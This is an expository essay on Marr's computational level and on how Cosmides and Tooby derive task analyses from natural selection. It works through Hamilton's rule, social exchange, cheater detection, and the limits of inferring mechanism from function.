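# From function to mechanism: Marr's computational level in evolutionary psychology and in the study of neural networks

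## What is Marr's computational level?

The computational level is the most abstract of the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to explain systems that process information, such as eyes, brains and calculating machines. It describes what a system computes and why that computation suits the system's task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure used for the computation, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation, for example in nerve cells or transistors. Marr (1982) held in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, that a full understanding needs all three levels and that the computational level is the critical one.

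Others have since applied Marr's scheme well beyond vision. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, drew on natural selection to work out what problems the human mind has to solve. The link between function and mechanism is easier to study in artificial neural networks, because the people who train a network know exactly what they rewarded and can look inside it for the procedure it learned. In both fields, researchers hope that knowing what a system is for narrows down how it works, but they disagree about how much.

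Marr came to the scheme after becoming disappointed with his 1969 theory of the cerebellum, which described this structure at the back of the brain as a memory device for learning movements. He later decided that even if the theory was right, it gave little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. Similarly, physiologists had found single cells that seemed to respond to hands, but this did not explain how to build a hand detector. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio concluded that the field lacked an analysis of the task itself, independent of the machinery. An early version of the scheme, in Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, with the choice of mechanism separate from the hardware. Marr worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, according to Poggio's report on his approach, died in November 1980, before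 *Vision* came out.

### The cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The register adds. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers. It maps (3, 4) to 7 whether one writes the numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and however one works out the answer. A system's computed function is the mapping from its inputs to its outputs.

That settles the "what". There remains the question why the register adds prices and does not, for example, multiply them. Marr's answer is that shoppers already accept certain rules for combining prices:

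1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone: a + 0 = a.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference: a + b = b + a.
3. Sorting the goods into piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).
4. A refund cancels a purchase: a + (−a) = 0.

Multiplication satisfies the second and third rules but breaks the first, because combining a five-dollar purchase with nothing would cost 5 × 0 = 0. A register that charged only for the most expensive item would satisfy the first three rules but break the fourth, because no refund could bring the total back to zero. Addition satisfies all four, and on Marr's account the register adds because these rules define addition.

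Marr called this last claim a mathematical theorem. Strictly, it is too strong, because clock arithmetic obeys the same four rules. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 7 = 2, but adding zero still changes nothing, order and grouping still make no difference, and every number still has an inverse (for 7, it is 5). A cash register that went back to zero at twelve dollars would obey all four rules but undercharge for any bill of twelve dollars or more. Adding one more rule, which shoppers surely accept, fixes this: an extra one-cent item raises any bill by one cent. By the grouping rule, adding n cents is then the same as adding one cent n times, so ordinary addition is the only function that satisfies all five rules. A list of constraints can therefore look complete and still allow more than one function.

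Real registers hold a limited number of digits, so any physical adder fails above some number. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, points out that an adder that fails only above 10^1,000,000 is for most purposes an adder, while one that fails above 7 probably is not. He doubts that any general rule determines how closely a device must match a function to count as computing it.

Marr called the whole argument, both the "what" and the "why", the "computational theory" of the cash register. A plainer name is task analysis, meaning a statement of the problem a system solves and what any solution must do.

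### One sum, several procedures

Nobody could build the cash register from the task analysis alone. The designer must first choose a way to write the numbers down, and then a procedure for operating on them. For example, to add 37 and 5 in decimal, one adds the right-hand digits (7 + 5 = 12), writes 2, and carries 1 to the 3, which gives 42. In binary, 37 is 100101 and 5 is 101. The same column method, now carrying whenever a column exceeds 1, gives 101010, which is 42. One can also keep the decimal numerals but use a different procedure, such as counting up five times from 37.

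Addition, as a mapping from two numbers to their sum, does not involve carrying. With tally marks, for example, one just pushes the two rows together. Carrying is part of adding in a number base, and Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, treat the carry function as a defining characteristic of base addition.

Decimal numerals make powers of ten easy to recognize but not powers of two, and binary numerals do the reverse. Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Procedures also differ in speed and in how well they tolerate errors. Counting up takes five steps for 37 + 5 and five thousand for 37 + 5,000, while the column method needs only four columns for the larger sum. Timing could therefore distinguish the two procedures even if both always gave the right answer.

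The next level is the hardware that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same column procedure as a cash register, using very different hardware. Registers also differ from one another. McClamrock mentions some that store digits as positions of a ten-notch metal wheel and others that store them as electrical states of a circuit. Another of Marr's examples was a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. It ran a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

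Marr described the three levels as only loosely coupled, and he thought people too often tried to explain a phenomenon at the wrong one. Physical mechanism mainly explains the afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb. It does not fully explain the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two orientations as one looks at it. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but few people would be satisfied with an explanation that left out the two cubes the drawing could represent.

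### The "why" lies outside the machine

Many readers of Marr think the computational level only specifies what has to be explained, usually as an input-output function, and that explanation begins at the algorithmic level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, think this reading leaves out the most distinctive part of Marr's scheme, which is explaining why a system computes one function and not another. They argue that this explanation has to take into account the environment in which the system works.

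Their example is part of the system that controls eye movements. It receives nerve signals that encode the velocity of the eye and delivers signals that encode its position. The "what" is therefore integration, the mathematical operation that accumulates a velocity over time into a distance. The "why" is a fact about eyes. Where an eye is now depends on where it was and on how it has moved since:

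position now = earlier position + ∫ velocity dt

Eye position is the integral of eye velocity, so a circuit that factorised its inputs would put the eye in the wrong place. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the circuit for horizontal movements appears to sit in two small brainstem structures. A complete wiring diagram of both would show how the circuit integrates, but explaining why it should integrate would still require knowing how velocity relates to position. This relation also helped researchers discover what the circuit computes. Once recordings had shown that it receives velocity signals and produces position signals, theorists quickly inferred that it integrates.

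Depth vision shows the dependence on the environment even more clearly. The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the brain has to match each point in one with the corresponding point in the other. Marr and Poggio proposed two different algorithms for this matching, both based on the same task analysis, which includes the assumption that depth varies smoothly almost everywhere. This assumption holds in our world because most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects instead. A brain there could be identical to ours and try to compute the same thing, but it would not find the right matches.

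If so, the "why" is an empirical matter, and Shagrir and Bechtel fault Marr for approaching it almost entirely through reflection. They recommend the example of James Gibson, a psychologist of perception whose followers measured what information light carries. One such study showed that the rate at which an image expands specifies the time to impact, even for a gannet accelerating into the sea. Shagrir and Bechtel add that work on the mechanism can change the description of the task. After Marr, neuroscientists found two streams of processing in the visual brain, one that serves to identify objects and another that, on a leading account, serves to guide action, so seeing is now described as at least two tasks.

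### Which level comes first?

Marr wanted research to start at the computational level because he thought the computations behind perception depend more on the problems to be solved than on the hardware that solves them. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like trying to "understand bird flight by studying only feathers". One needs to understand aerodynamics first, and then the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense. Marr was arguing against the physiologist Horace Barlow, who had proposed that a description of what nerve cells do and how they influence one another would be enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. In *Vision* (1982), Marr objected that simply thinking about neurons will never explain depth vision.

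The comparison with flight is good, but it makes the method look a little better than it is. Someone studying feathers can use aerodynamics, which is a developed science, and the designer of a cash register can use arithmetic. In much of psychology, nobody has a finished theory of the task.

Love (2015) argues in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* that theories built at the computational level alone have too few constraints. A theorist assumes that people behave optimally and compares the optimum with what they do. If the two disagree, the theorist can revise the assumed environment or goal until they agree. This method leaves out reaction times, brain imaging and much of child development.

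Love would start from the algorithmic level and work outward to the other levels, because a model at the algorithmic level must fit both behaviour and brain data. For example, psychologists had argued for decades over whether people sort objects by comparing them with remembered examples or with an abstract prototype. Both models fitted people's choices very well, but brain responses during a classic version of the task fitted the remembered-examples model better.

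Part of this complaint does not apply to Marr's own account. Love uses "computational level" in a later, now popular sense, to mean the optimal function under some set of assumptions. Marr did say that one might show a computation to be optimal "in some sense", but Bechtel and Shagrir note that he wanted to identify the function a system actually computes, though in idealised form.

Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, raise an objection that does not depend on optimality. They observe that answers to "why" typically rely on a background theory such as evolution and are more speculative than answers to "what". Theories of function alone are also hard to test. Cooper, with Yule and Fox, had simulated people learning to diagnose virtual patients by asking about one symptom at a time. One class of model updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, another adjusted the strength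 of associations, and a third tested hypotheses. The Bayesian model needed an added confirmation bias, the associative model a little noise, and the hypothesis-testing model a fading memory. With these additions, all three reproduced the key effects in people's behaviour, so the behavioural data could not distinguish between them. Cooper and Peebles conclude that explanation at the computational level cannot proceed without tight coupling to the algorithmic level.

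The two camps are closer than this suggests. Marr used behavioural experiments to choose between algorithms. Bechtel and Shagrir, who defend his levels, hold that each level constrains the others, since the information in an environment limits which algorithms could work and the available components rule some out. The camps mainly disagree about how far one can trust a task analysis before there is a mechanism to check it against. One can trust it completely for a cash register, but for a mind it depends on the quality of the evidence about the task, which is often thin.

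### Three things called "function"

Arguments from function to mechanism easily go wrong because "function" can mean the effect that selection favoured, the mapping a system carries out, or the score that training improves.

The adaptive function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. If individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring because of what those variants do, then the successful variants become more common over the generations. The heart's adaptive function is pumping, because pumping kept ancestors alive to reproduce. The thumping sound is a by-product. McClamrock uses the heart to show how a wrong guess about function can misdirect research. Someone who thought the heart was for making noise would study the resonant frequencies of its chambers. Selection also cannot design traits from scratch. As Love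 remarks, it works with the current gene pool, and the intermediate forms have to reproduce too.

A computed function is a mapping, and a claim about it describes what a system does now, whatever its history. Marr's account of the housefly shows that this function can differ from the effect for which the system was selected. In one of the fly's control systems, the computed function maps the angle of a small moving patch in the visual field, and the speed at which that angle changes, to a twisting force that swings the fly towards the patch. The settings are right for another fly a few inches away, and selection presumably favoured the system because it helped flies intercept other flies. But the mapping applies to any patch of suitable apparent size, so the fly will also chase a falling leaf, or an elephant a hundred yards away, which it will fail to intercept. Marr commented that the fly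 has energy to spare for such mistakes.

The training loss belongs to artificial neural networks. A network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, and the training loss is a number that scores the network's outputs on its training data. For a network that is learning to add, each training example is a pair of numbers a and b with their sum, and a simple choice of loss is the average squared error:

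L = average of (output − (a + b))²

If the network answers 40 to 37 + 5, that example contributes 4 to the average. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates for every weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a great many times, with all the weights moving at once.

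Engineers write the training loss themselves, whereas biologists have to infer an adaptive function from evidence about the past. This gives engineers a large advantage, but knowing the loss isn't enough to know which function the network computes. The loss scores only the answers to the training sums, while the network will return an answer for any pair of numbers, including pairs that weren't in the training examples.

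## How did Cosmides and Tooby derive a task analysis from natural selection?

Marr explained why a cash register adds by pointing to rules about prices that shoppers already accept, but he did not ask why they accept them. Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Function to Structure*, object that this explanation stops too early. Users' intuitions are a reasonable place to stop for a cash register, because someone built it to suit its users. But intuitions come from the brain, which is also an information-processing device, so one can ask the same questions about the brain that Marr asked about the register, namely what problem it solves and why it solves that problem rather than another.

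Cosmides and Tooby start from natural selection, the only part of the evolutionary process that builds complex, functionally organised structures. Selection can build them only for adaptive problems, which are problems that recurred over many generations and whose solution increased reproduction. Exchanging benefits is one such problem, and buying groceries is a recent form of it. On the evidence they cite, humans and their ancestors have exchanged benefits for at least two million years. They think our feelings about fair dealing come from mechanisms that evolved for such exchange.

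They add that this would have helped Marr with the cash register itself. Most registers have a drawer that stays locked until the clerk enters a new set of prices. They also have two rolls of paper tape, one for the customer and one that winds into a part of the machine the clerk can't reach. The lock and the second roll make sense once one sees that exchange gives people opportunities to cheat. The rules of addition don't explain either feature.

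The lock is a good example, but it is an easier case than the brain because we can ask the manufacturer what a lock is for.

### Why the theory applies to mechanisms

After E. O. Wilson published *Sociobiology* in 1975, many researchers expected evolutionary theory to transform the social sciences, and they looked for cases where people behave in the way that would leave them the most descendants. *From Evolution to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1987) calls this search a conceptual wrong turn.

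They point out that people shaped by natural selection need not all behave alike, and their behaviour need not look optimal. Individuals' interests conflict, so an encounter often can't turn out best for both parties. The best course for one person also depends on that person's size, health and allies. Finally, selection adapted people to past conditions. Our species spent over 99% of its history hunting and gathering, and a mechanism that worked well then may work badly in a modern city.

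On this view, people share the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Selection gave us digestion by giving us teeth, enzymes and a stomach, and it can shape behaviour only by shaping whatever produces it. Two people with the same mechanism will act differently in different situations, much as one computer program gives different outputs for different inputs.

Evolutionary theory gives little guidance for finding a mechanism in the nerve cells, because different hardware can do the same job, as in cash registers. Cosmides and Tooby therefore apply the theory at what they call the cognitive level, which describes a mechanism by the information it takes in and what it does with that information. For example, a herring gull chick pecks at a red dot on its parent's beak, and the parent responds by bringing up food.

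The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* likewise describes a field that treats the mind as a collection of information-processing mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby argue that evolutionary theory fits the cognitive level best because that level specifies what a mechanism is for, and the theory of natural selection explains what biological structures are for.

This argument conflates what a mechanism is for, which belongs to Marr's computational level, with the program it follows, which belongs to his algorithmic level. Cosmides and Tooby themselves put programs at the algorithmic level in 1995. A theory of function bears on the computational level, but the claim that it also tells us much about programs needs a separate argument.

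### Two questions and five sources of constraint

By 1995 Cosmides and Tooby had reduced constructing a task analysis to two questions: what is the adaptive problem, and what information would have been available in ancestral environments for solving it?

The question about information is easy to overlook, but it can save a researcher from a mistake. Suppose an experiment found that people are kinder to those who look like them. One might conclude that the brain recognises relatives by comparing their faces with one's own. Cosmides and Tooby think this unlikely, because our ancestors had no mirrors and so had only a poor idea of what they looked like. They did know what their mothers looked like. The sensible next experiment would test whether resemblance to the mother explains the result. (Still water reflects too, so the argument makes the self-comparison unlikely without excluding it.)

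To answer the two questions, they list five sources of constraint:

1. Evolutionary biology gives a more precise definition of what Marr called the goal of processing. The goal of an artefact is whatever its designer wanted. The goal of an evolved mechanism is its adaptive function.
2. Game theory supplies models of selection for cases where the success of one individual's behaviour depends on what others do.
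3. Evolvability constraints are conditions that a design must meet if selection is not to remove it. One asks whether a design with certain properties could have evolved, or whether alternative designs would have displaced it.
4. Fossils, archaeology and studies of living hunter-gatherers provide information about the ancestral environment. Cosmides and Tooby picture nomadic bands of perhaps 50 to 100 people, mostly relatives, who had little opportunity to store food.
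5. Other animals face some of the same problems, and biologists can study the procedures they use. Humans may or may not use the same ones.

These sources are not equally certain. An evolvability constraint follows from the mathematics of selection, so it holds, as Cosmides and Tooby say, for any species on any planet. Researchers have to reconstruct the size of a Pleistocene band from scattered evidence. A task analysis usually needs both kinds of premise, and then it can be no more certain than the reconstruction. Reaction times and brain recordings can constrain a theory of social reasoning just as they constrain a theory of memory, so Cosmides and Tooby go too far when they claim that evolutionary analyses are the only source of constraints on the processes behind human social behaviour.

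The 1987 chapter set out a six-step research procedure, which Tooby and Cosmides repeated two years later in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*. The researcher models the adaptive problem, works out how it would have appeared in the Pleistocene, and catalogues the information-processing problems an organism must solve to deal with it. These three steps make up the task analysis. The researcher then identifies the features any solution must have, proposes candidate programs, and runs experiments to eliminate the wrong ones. The last step is to compare the surviving program with how people behave today. Tooby and Cosmides complain that their colleagues jump from the first step to the last.

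Research on incest avoidance shows why the steps between evolution and behaviour matter. Unrelated children who grew up together in the crèche of a kibbutz, an Israeli communal settlement, tend to avoid sex with one another as adults. Someone who only checks behaviour against evolutionary expectations would have to record this as a failure, since avoiding an unrelated partner brings no benefit. Tooby and Cosmides treat the error as a clue to the mechanism, which apparently responds to a shared childhood. They compare it with the errors that linguists use to study how children learn grammar.

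### Hamilton's rule as a task analysis

Their most fully worked example of an evolvability constraint comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who asked in 1964 when selection would favour helping a relative at a cost to oneself. His answer was that helping pays when

rB > C

Here C is how much the help reduces the helper's reproduction, and B is how much it increases the relative's. Relatedness, r, is the probability that the relative carries, through a common ancestor, the same gene as one picked at random from the helper.

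For full siblings r is 1/2, because whichever parent passed the gene to one of them had an even chance of passing it to the other. For first cousins r is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, because three things must be true, each with probability 1/2 given the ones before it. The gene must have come from the parent who is related to the cousin, that parent's sibling must also carry it, and the sibling must have passed it to the cousin.

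Suppose an act of help costs the helper 1 and brings the relative 3. For a sibling, rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so helping pays. For a cousin it is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and helping doesn't pay. Now compare three programs that each meet one sibling and one cousin in need:

| Program | Gain from meeting the sibling | Gain from meeting the cousin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the sibling only | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
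| Helps neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps both | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.375 − 1 = −0.625 | −0.125 |

An organism whose program can't distinguish siblings from cousins has to treat them alike. If it meets equal numbers of each, their average relatedness is (1/2 + 1/8) / 2 = 0.3125. Multiplying this by the benefit of 3 gives 0.9375, just below the cost of 1, so the organism does best to help neither. It then misses a gain of 0.5 each time it meets a sibling. To get that gain, it needs a cue that distinguishes siblings from cousins.

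In 1987 Cosmides and Tooby argued that Hamilton's rule alone is not a complete task analysis, because it only defines which behaviour counts as adaptive. The analysis must also state what an organism has to find out in order to behave that way, which is how they get from selection to psychology. They derive four subtasks: the organism must identify its kin, estimate how closely each is related to it, estimate how much an act would harm the organism and help the relative, and combine these estimates in a decision that agrees with the rule.

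The difficulty of each subtask depends on the species. Vampire bats help relatives by feeding them regurgitated blood, and Cosmides and Tooby suggest that a bat could estimate costs and benefits directly from the volume of blood. People help one another with food, childcare and support in fights, so a human program would need some way to compare these different kinds of help. The reliability of kinship cues also varies between species. Growing up in the same place is a reliable sign of siblinghood in some species, but it can't distinguish siblings from cousins where they grow up together.

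An imperfect cue can still be useful. Suppose that 90% of siblings and 20% of cousins grow up in the helper's household (invented figures). Again assuming equal numbers of siblings and cousins, the average relatedness among housemates is about 0.43, so help worth 3 to them is worth 1.3 to the helper's genes, more than the helper gives up. Among the other relatives, the average is about 0.17, and the same help is worth only 0.5. A program that helps only housemates would gain 0.325 for every one sibling and one cousin it meets, compared with 0.5 for a program that never makes a mistake and 0 for one that never helps.

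The organism also doesn't always need a cue to tell siblings from cousins. If the benefit of helping is less than twice the cost, selection doesn't favor helping even a sibling. If it is more than eight times the cost, selection favors helping cousins too. The right decision depends on telling them apart only when the benefit falls between these limits. To derive the need for a cue, therefore, one must know roughly how large the costs and benefits were in ancestral life, which Hamilton's rule doesn't specify.

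In 1987 Cosmides and Tooby wrote that programs that violate Hamilton's rule cannot be selected for, and in 1989 they limited this to programs that do so "significantly and systematically". Even the later version needs qualification. If the benefit rises from 3 to 4 while the cost stays at 1, a program that helps every relative gains 1 on each sibling and loses 0.5 on each cousin. It does better than a program that never helps, although it breaks the rule with every cousin it meets. Selection works on the variants that exist, so if none can distinguish siblings from cousins, the indiscriminate helper will spread.

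One can defend the rule by reading r as the average relatedness of everyone the program treats alike. That average is still 0.3125, and 0.3125 × 4 = 1.25, so the indiscriminate helper obeys the rule. But on this reading, a program can obey the rule without distinguishing siblings from cousins. Whether a species evolved the ability to distinguish them then depends on which cues were available and which variants arose. Cosmides and Tooby accept the point about cues, writing that selection cannot produce a mechanism for identifying kin without a cue that reliably correlates with kinship.

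The subtasks also specify only what the behaviour must be sensitive to, not how the program achieves this, though they sound like steps in a calculation. For example, a bird that feeds whatever sits in its nest will usually feed its own young without estimating anyone's relatedness, and Cosmides and Tooby note that different species may recognise kin by quite different programs.

Even so, Hamilton's rule has been useful. Hardly anybody would think of it by intuition, and Cosmides and Tooby say that behavioural ecologists began to find mechanisms in other animals that conform to it only after Hamilton published it. They also use the rule to argue that a general-purpose learner could never work out from experience how much to help its relatives.

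### The task analysis of social exchange

Most of the people one deals with are not close relatives, and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to help them. Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for reasoning about social exchange*, define social exchange as interaction in which one party provides a benefit on condition that the other provides one in return. But the two benefits rarely change hands at the same time. If someone rescues another person from an attack, the rescued person can't return the favour until the rescuer is in trouble too, and may then decide not to.

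Cosmides and Tooby (1989), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part II*, analyse this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Let each of two players be able to do the other a favour that costs the giver 1 and brings the receiver 3. One player's gains are then as follows:

| | The partner does the favour | The partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The player does the favour | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
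| The player cheats | 3 | 0 |

A player gains more by cheating whatever the partner does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the partner cheats. In a single encounter, therefore, both players do best to cheat, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. The same happens over several rounds if both know in advance how many there will be. Both will cheat in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning carries back to the first.

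Cooperation becomes possible when the players are likely to meet again and neither knows how often. Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's previous move. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two players who both use tit for tat gain 2 each per round, or an average of 20 each per game. Someone who always cheats gains 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that.

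A player who always cooperates does much worse against such a cheater, losing 10 over the ten rounds while the cheater gains 30. Selection would soon remove indiscriminate cooperators from any population that contained cheaters.

Tit for tat can resist cheaters only if the chance of another round is high enough. With these payoffs, Axelrod's formula gives a threshold of 1/3, which is the cost divided by the benefit. Relatedness has to exceed the same ratio in Hamilton's rule. Exchange can therefore evolve between strangers under much the same condition as help between relatives, except that the chance of meeting again replaces relatedness.

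Cosmides and Tooby argue that ancestral humans met these conditions. They lived long lives in small, fairly stable bands, so someone they had helped would probably still be there when they needed help. They also hunted animals too big for one person to eat. A successful hunter lost very little by giving away meat, and might have nothing the next day.

Cosmides and Tooby conclude from the model that the human capacity for exchange could not have evolved without procedures that detect cheating and trigger a response against it. To cooperate successfully, a program has to represent what each party gives up and receives, identify who has taken a benefit without returning one, and exclude that individual or retaliate.

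Other requirements come from how humans live. People who exchange favours with many others have to recognise them individually and remember how each has behaved. They must also make their own wishes known and work out what others want. They have to represent costs and benefits in a way that does not depend on particular goods. Cosmides and Tooby contrast humans with cleaner fish, which eat the parasites off larger fish that would otherwise eat the cleaners. The terms of that exchange never change, so selection could build them into the fish. Humans exchange tools, information and help in fights, as well as things that nobody had invented in the Pleistocene. One of Cosmides and Tooby's examples is a seafood importer from Dallas who told the *Wall Street Journal* that he paid only with his American Express Platinum Card on first dates because it attracted women.

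Next they define cheating. Suppose the owner of an axe says, "If you borrow my axe, you give me some of the meat." Someone who hasn't borrowed the axe can't have cheated, and neither can someone who has handed over the meat. A program that looks for cheaters should ignore these people and check anyone who has borrowed the axe and anyone who has given nothing.

The owner could also reverse the offer and say, "If you give me some of the meat, you borrow my axe." The possible cheaters are still the same people. But logically, this sentence is false only if someone gave meat and did not borrow the axe. A program that tested the sentence by logic would therefore check those who gave meat and those who did not borrow the axe, and neither group could have cheated the owner.

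Cosmides used this difference in experiments in which people chose which of four cards to turn over to check whether anyone had broken a rule. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit that men had to earn with a facial tattoo, and 73% of people picked the cards of possible cheaters. When the rule just described who ate what, 23% made the same choice. When she reversed the wording of the rule about earning the benefit, 71% still picked the possible cheaters, although logic required other cards. Psychologists disagree about whether such results show an evolved cheater detector, a more general skill at reasoning about permissions and duties, or an effect of how people understand the rules.

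Some parts of this task analysis follow more directly from selection than others. The model directly implies that cooperators must do something about cheaters. The need to recognise individuals doesn't follow as directly, because, as Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge in a footnote, animals that cannot recognise one another can still cooperate to a limited extent if they always stay near the same few partners. The model also doesn't determine how much cooperators need to remember. Tit for tat needs only the partner's last move, but real exchanges differ in size and people's circumstances change, so Cosmides and Tooby suggest that a better program might also track a partner's reputation, strength, past payoffs and chances of moving away.

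Cosmides and Tooby openly go beyond natural selection when they distinguish threats from offers. "If you call the police, then I'll shoot you" has the same grammatical form as an offer, but it is clearly a threat. They propose that people measure costs and benefits from a baseline, which is what they expected to happen anyway. A person who accepts an offer incurs a cost to get above the baseline, while a person who gives in to a threat only avoids falling below it. This account is plausible, but Cosmides and Tooby concede that natural selection theory in its simplest form doesn't require a baseline, since an organism could rank outcomes from better to worse without one. The task analysis thus relies more on ordinary psychological conjecture as it gets closer to describing a program.

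### How few is "very few"?

Cosmides and Tooby accept that different programs can perform the same function. In 1987 they wrote that evolutionary theory doesn't uniquely specify which programs accomplish a given function. In 1989 they allowed that a clever programmer could design many different algorithms for solving the problems of social exchange. In 1995 they made the same point with the proverb that there are many ways to skin a cat.

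In the same 1995 chapter, however, Cosmides and Tooby also write that "very few cognitive programs are capable of solving any given adaptive problem", because the demands of a task radically limit the possible solutions. They conclude that a theory of function reduces the possibilities to a number that researchers can manage. They later make the same claim about social exchange, that very few programs satisfy the evolvability constraints.

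Cosmides and Tooby point to past successes instead of listing the candidate programs for any adaptive problem or estimating how many there are. Biologists discovered previously unknown aspects of the psychology of chimpanzees, baboons, vampire bats and coral-reef fish by working out which features a program for social exchange must have. Cosmides and Tooby say this strategy worked because so few programs meet the constraints, and they regard their own experiments on humans as another such success.

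But the strategy would have worked just as well if there were many such programs. If every possible solution must include some way of detecting cheaters, a researcher who looks for one will find it. Similarly, there are many procedures for adding 37 and 5, and every correct one gives 42.

Their earlier papers make a more modest claim in similar words. In 1987 they wrote that in most cases "very few cues" from a species' ancestral environment would have been reliable and accessible enough for recognising kin. This claim is easier to believe, and biologists can check it one species at a time. But many different programs could use the same few cues, because they could weigh and combine them in different ways.

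The 1989 paper's account of social exchange even seems to contradict the later claim. In that paper, Cosmides and Tooby report that Axelrod had found "many decision rules" that cooperate with cooperators and act against cheaters. Any of these rules could have evolved in humans, other things being equal, and Cosmides and Tooby say that only evidence can show which one did.

Counting a small set of strategies shows how both statements can look right. The simplest strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depend only on the previous round and involve no chance. Such a strategy needs a first move and a response to each of four situations, since each player either cooperated or cheated in the previous round. That makes five choices with two options each, or 2⁵ = 32 strategies. If the strategy must begin by cooperating, continue after mutual cooperation, and cheat as soon as its partner cheats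 it, three of the five choices are fixed and 2² = 4 strategies remain. One is tit for tat, which cooperates again once the partner does, and another never cooperates again after being cheated.

Four out of 32 is a manageable number. But if a strategy can take the last two rounds into account, there are about two million possibilities, and the same requirements leave some eight thousand, though some of these differ only in situations that never come up. The requirements now exclude more than 99% of the strategies, a larger share than before. But "very few" is true only of the proportion that remains, and someone who has to find the right strategy by experiment needs the number to be small. Each strategy is also only a rule about what to do, and more than one program could carry it out.

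Cosmides and Tooby give a partial reply in the 1989 paper. They say that showing some mechanism could in theory solve the problem misses their point, because selection should have produced mechanisms that solve it quickly, reliably, efficiently and without explicit instruction. This makes the claim more plausible, since fewer programs will be fast and reliable than will merely work. But it also changes the claim, because a program's speed depends on the machinery that runs it, which a statement of the adaptive problem does not describe.

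One can accept that a task analysis tells researchers what to look for without accepting any claim about how many programs could solve the problem. The claim that needs testing is the stronger one from 1995, that once we know an adaptive problem and the information our ancestors had for solving it, few enough programs could solve the problem for experiments to identify the right one.

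## Can a task analysis rule out a general-purpose learner?

Cosmides and Tooby think a task analysis can eliminate a whole class of mechanisms at once, which would narrow the search faster than any list of design features. They argue against the view that people learn how to treat their relatives, and most other things, through one general-purpose process that starts with no specific information about relatives.

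In 1987 Cosmides and Tooby introduced the "computational theory test", a test of whether a proposed mechanism can solve the adaptive problem. In 1995 they described two ways to apply it. One is to run the mechanism as a computer program. The other, the solvability test, is to work out on paper whether the mechanism could succeed with the information available to it. They took the solvability test from research on language. If a program can learn grammar only when somebody points out its mistakes, and nobody does this for children, then children don't use that program.

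A mechanism that fails the test is out, however natural it seems. Passing means much less, since several incompatible mechanisms may pass.

### The argument from Hamilton's rule

Cosmides and Tooby apply the test to a "content-free" mind, which knows only what general processes can validly derive from perception. They imagine an ancestral hunter-gatherer with such a mind who meets a relative in need. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

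1. To treat relatives adaptively, she must help when Hamilton's rule favours it, that is, when rB > C.
2. A content-free learner can acquire this rule only from what she observes or from what other people teach her.
3. Nothing she sees when she meets a relative tells her how much to help, and nothing that happens afterwards tells her whether she helped too much, too little or the right amount.
4. Her relatives will not teach her the rule, because selection has designed them to teach a different one.
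5. Therefore a content-free learner could not acquire the rule.
6. Since breaking the rule is costly, selection would also have replaced such a learner with a design that follows it.

Step 4 relies on the biologist Robert Trivers's 1974 work on conflict between parents and offspring. A mother is equally related to all her children, so her genes gain whenever one child helps another and the benefit to the recipient (B) exceeds the cost to the helper (C). But a daughter is twice as closely related to herself as to her brother, so her genes gain from helping him only if B > 2C. If B is 1.5 and C is 1, selection favours a mother who urges her daughter to help and a daughter who resists.

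This shows that parents are biased teachers, which is less than the argument claims. When the benefit is more than twice the cost, mother and daughter agree that the daughter should help her brother, and when it is less than the cost, they agree that she shouldn't. A daughter who always obeyed would be somewhat too generous to him, but she would be right in the cases where they agree. Cosmides and Tooby make a better objection to learning from others in their 1987 chapter, where they point out that imitation is useless unless the people one imitates have already solved the problem. If the mother is a content-free learner too, she has no solution to pass on.

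The conclusion therefore depends mainly on step 3, which the 1987 chapter supports with a more general argument. If a person tried to learn everything from one standard, the number of grandchildren she will have, she could not even work out whether to eat fruit or faeces. She can't live two lives and compare them. If she watches other people, their diets are only one of many things that affect how many grandchildren they have, and the results arrive two generations late. Nor can any simpler signal replace grandchildren in every part of life, because mistakes take different forms. With close relatives, for example, it is a mistake to have sex, to withhold help that would be worthwhile, or to infect them with a disease.

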